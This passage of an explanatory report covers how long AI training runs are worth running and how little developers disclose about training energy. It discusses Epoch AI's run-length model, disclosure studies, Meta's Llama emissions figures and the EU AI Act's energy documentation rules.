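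where H₀ is the performance a dollar buys today. Starting later means better chips but less time to use them. Delaying the start by a day costs a share 1 ÷ (T − S) of the running time and gains a share g in performance, so the best length is where these balance:

best length = 1 ÷ g

Better methods add to g because they get more out of each operation. The research group Epoch AI has since updated the inputs, estimating that chips' performance per dollar improves 1.35 times a year and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold a year. The growth rates are the natural logarithms of these factors, 0.30 and 1.10, which sum to 1.40. The best length is then 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

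Training runs are approaching that length. In Epoch AI's data on 38 leading language models released since 2020, training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that pace, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Sevilla and colleagues worked out several versions with their original growth rates, and added another in May 2026.

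| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 1.2 years |
| Chips, methods and budget, with chips added during the run | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budget | 6.5 months |

The rate at which methods improve is the most uncertain input. If they improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, Epoch AI's calculation would give 4.6 months. The faster rate is relevant because OpenAI's pretraining losses have begun falling about seven times as fast as before.

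The model also assumes that developers buy their chips for one run and that progress is smooth. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests the model against 95 past runs. The longest took six months, which exceeded only the tightest of the model's limits at the time, 5.4 months. But developers did not seem to choose run lengths the way the model describes. On average their GPUs were 2.5 years out of date, and longer runs consistently got more computation per dollar, so many developers could have gained by training for longer. The post also notes that chips keep their value after a run ends, so buying them late and using them briefly is less wasteful.

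In a reply to the post, a member of Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still defended an upper limit of about a year on training runs. That seems reasonable, since a limit can hold even if nobody calculates it. A developer whose run takes two years will probably release a model that rivals have already passed.

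This limit applies to money but not to energy. Running the same chips for longer spreads their purchase price over more computation, but it doesn't get more computation from each kilowatt-hour. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result threefold a year, waiting three months saves about 24% of the energy, even on the same chips, and waiting longer always saves more. The only drawback is getting the model later, which can be a serious loss if many people would use it.

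### The runs before the final one

All these comparisons concern the final run, which produces the released model and takes a minority of research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final run's share of research computing spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, basic research and unreleased models.

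By OpenAI's figures, making the final runs 20% longer would add about 2% to research computing costs, while cutting all other research computing by 20% would save about 18%. Better ways of dropping weak trial runs could therefore save more than any decision about when to stop the final run.

The shares are rough. Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the Chinese companies used their GPUs and what they paid per hour, and a single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total. They also measured spending, not energy. Final runs probably use a larger share of the energy than of the money, because experiments leave GPUs idle more often and idle GPUs draw less power. Some of the remaining spending produces better methods that make the next model cheaper to train, so it isn't all waste that a developer could cut.

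## What developers disclose about training energy

A model's total training energy and final accuracy are not enough to judge whether the second half of training was worth its energy. Suppose a developer reports that a model took 480 kWh to train and is 84.4% accurate. If the model was 83.7% accurate at the halfway point, the last 240 kWh added 0.7 points, at about 340 kWh per point. If it was 75% accurate, the same 240 kWh added 9.4 points, at about 26 kWh per point.

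To tell the two cases apart, the outsider would need:

- **Accuracy or loss at intermediate lengths.** Finished shorter runs are better evidence than copies saved partway through a long one.
- **Energy for each stage of training.** Within one stage, steady power lets an outsider divide the total by the number of steps. That fails when a total mixes stages that draw different amounts of power, as those of Olmo 3 did.
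- **The number and length of the trial runs.** Together these can use more energy than the final run.

### How often developers publish energy figures

In 2020, Peter Henderson and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 NeurIPS papers. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, 17 gave some measure of computing, one gave some energy figures and none gave carbon emissions. This may be because authors who compete on accuracy have little reason to report energy use. Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers and found that only 10% of those from ACL and 20% of those from CVPR presented a gain in efficiency.

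Castaño (2023), in *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models*, found that the share of models with emissions figures had stalled on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. By 2026 the site held over two million model pages. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that only 2,422 of them, about one in 800, had an entry for emissions. Many of those entries contained errors.

The same study tested how well outsiders can estimate a model's training emissions. For 292 models with published emissions, about 74% of its estimates were within a factor of two of the developer's figure. That is accurate enough to distinguish a small model from a huge one, but a twofold error is as large as the effect of doubling the length of a training run.

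Disclosure among prominent models rose and then fell. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025. No developer published energy or emissions directly before 2019. The share of models with directly published figures peaked at 10% of those released in 2022, then dropped as companies turned to commercial models and kept their training details private. The 10% includes rough estimates based on a chip's rated power.

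The researchers also looked at which models people used through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens went through models with no environmental disclosure, 14% through models with enough published detail for an outside estimate, and 2% through models with direct figures. Arcep's *Generative AI* (2026), a report by the French telecoms regulator, mistakenly gives the 84% as a share of the 754 models rather than of usage.

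*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information about their main models. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclosed none of the key environmental information. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, got credit for information on the energy used in the final training run and on computing that included research and development. This credit doesn't prove that they published the figures, because a company can also get it by naming the supplier that holds a missing figure.

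AI21 Labs put its training energy at 570,000 to 760,000 kWh in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Even the 2024 range was too wide to help much here, since its ends differ by a quarter of the larger figure.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat their computing as a competitive advantage. That would fit with OpenAI publishing the pretraining losses of its base models in November 2026 but not the computation used to train them. IBM's full marks show that companies can choose to disclose, though its business customers may also ask more questions than a chatbot's users do.

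### What a published total includes

Published totals are hard to interpret without knowing which training runs they cover. The best-known example is the claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon dioxide as five cars do in their lifetimes. Luccioni and colleagues trace it to a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell (one of their co-authors) and others. The five-car figure, 284 tonnes, was that paper's estimate for an automated search through many possible network designs. Its estimate for one ordinary training job was about 12 kilograms. Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use in 2025 and found that 9 still repeated the five-cars claim.

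Meta's figures raise a similar problem. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) calls Meta the most transparent developer on training emissions because it publishes GPU-hours, chip type and tonnes of carbon dioxide for each Llama release. The paper gives 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3.3, but Luccioni and colleagues cite the same figure for the whole Llama 3 family. Reading it as one model's footprint could therefore be far off.

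Meta also reports zero emissions for the same training under market-based accounting, which counts the renewable electricity it has bought. The 11,390 tonnes is a location-based figure, calculated from the carbon intensity of the local grid. The market-based figure is useless for judging whether to train longer, because it would still be zero if Meta had trained for twice as long.

Trial runs are the least visible part of training energy. Schwartz and colleagues noted that researchers often under-report how many experiments they ran. Wan and colleagues give two rare breakdowns, of spending rather than energy. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for searching through settings, the final pretraining run, and later training with its experiments. The company Writer spent about $6 million on computing and $1.5 million on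 research and development. Because the split varies so much between developers, an outsider can't estimate a whole project's energy from its final run.

### Energy statements and accuracy curves

Researchers have proposed better reporting since at least 2019, when Lottick, Susai and colleagues, in *Energy Usage Reports*, released software that measures a program's energy use and automatically writes a report on it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) argued that nobody can weigh a model's computing, energy use and carbon emissions against its benefits unless its developers report them. It suggested that conferences award green badges or require these figures for submission.

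McDonald and colleagues proposed that the ethics statement in a conference paper also describe what its authors did to save energy, and they ended their own paper with an example. This "energy statement" gives the total energy used by their experiments (782 kWh), the source of most of the electricity and when the experiments ran. They conceded that counting every trial run may be difficult.

A statement like this reports only energy use. Without a breakdown by experiment or accuracy figures, it can't show whether any one run went on too long. For BERT, however, such a statement would have supplied most of the missing information, because Devlin and colleagues had already plotted accuracy against training steps. Given the energy of the million-step run, a reader could have estimated the energy used in the last 500,000 steps and divided it by the accuracy gained.

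Schwartz and colleagues wanted papers to include a curve of accuracy against budget. The method they recommend calculates the best accuracy a developer can expect from a given amount of computation spent on trying out settings. If F(v) is the share of trials that score v or lower, and the trials are independent, then

chance that the best of n trials scores v or lower = F(v)ⁿ

Suppose that each trial uses 240 kWh and is equally likely to reach 82%, 83%, 84% or 85%.

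| Trials | Energy (kWh) | Expected best accuracy | Energy per added point (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 83.5% | – |
| 2 | 480 | 84.1% | 380 |
| 4 | 960 | 84.6% | 980 |
| 8 | 1,920 | 84.9% | 3,400 |

The curve shows when to stop searching and whether a method beat its rival only because researchers tried more settings for it. But its horizontal axis is the number of trials, and testing premise 2 requires a curve with training length on that axis. Schwartz and colleagues came closer to this when they suggested reporting results after training on 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. Tenfold steps are too coarse to show what one doubling adds, but a developer could use smaller steps near the end.

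### The EU's documentation duty

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that covers training energy. Article 53 requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used.

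An estimate of this kind is usually chip-hours multiplied by an assumed power, so it automatically rises in proportion to training time and can't serve as evidence for premise 1.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Another duty in the same article of the law is to publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models were already on the EU market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to do so, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025).

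The European Commission has since proposed amendments to the Act after consultations in 2025 revealed problems in applying it. Arcep's report of May 2026 still describes the energy duty in its original form.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply and includes a *Model Documentation Form*. A company that signs the code can fill in the form or record the same information another way. The form separates the information required for the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models, from that required for national authorities and for "downstream providers", the businesses that build products on the model.

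| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Days, and chip-days by type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Computation | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
| How the provider measured or estimated the energy | Short description | Same | Nothing |

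The AI Office could divide the energy by the chip-days to get average power per chip and spot an implausible total. But the form has no space for energy by stage, accuracy partway through training or the number of trial runs. One energy total satisfies the form, although *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, describes the duty as covering a "breakdown" of energy consumption. Companies may also enter "N/A" for energy if a cloud or hardware supplier withholds information they need for an estimate, as long as they explain what is missing.

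Few people will see even that total. Under the code's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office receives the figures only if it requests them, stating a legal basis and a purpose. National authorities must request them through the AI Office. Everyone who receives the figures must protect trade secrets. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing them. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt if they meet certain conditions, unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

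Arcep concludes that these duties do not amount to a real system for collecting environmental data, and wants national regulators to collect and publish the data. It contrasts them with the EU's energy efficiency directive, which requires data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use in a standard format. But that rule covers buildings, and a building's annual total doesn't show how much energy went to any one model.

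The EU may later ask developers to disclose more. In spring 2026 the Commission consulted them on how to measure the energy used to train and run AI. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the results will inform a measurement framework and possibly an energy label. A label showing a model's energy use and final accuracy would help customers choose between models, but it would have the same gap as the 480 kWh example.

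### What one total can settle

A single total is still useful because it puts an upper bound on the energy that the last part of a run could have wasted. Luccioni and colleagues list 3,500 megawatt-hours for pretraining Meta's Llama 4 Scout. If the model wrote 10 billion replies, pretraining would come to 0.35 Wh per reply, and the last tenth of the run to about 0.035 Wh. A free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh to write a short answer, so the last tenth would matter little even if it had achieved nothing. If the model wrote only a million replies, the last tenth would come to 350 Wh per reply, and whether it improved the model would matter a great deal.

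This calculation needs the number of uses as well as the energy, and Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. A model's total training energy also can't show what the last tenth of training achieved. Comparing totals between models doesn't help, because the totals vary mostly with the models' size and how much text they trained on. The pretraining figures that Luccioni and colleagues list range from 0.8 to 3,500 megawatt-hours.

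Developers usually track loss on held-out text throughout pretraining, so they already have much of the missing information. If they published that loss curve with the energy total, outsiders could roughly estimate how much energy each unit of loss reduction took near the end of pretraining.
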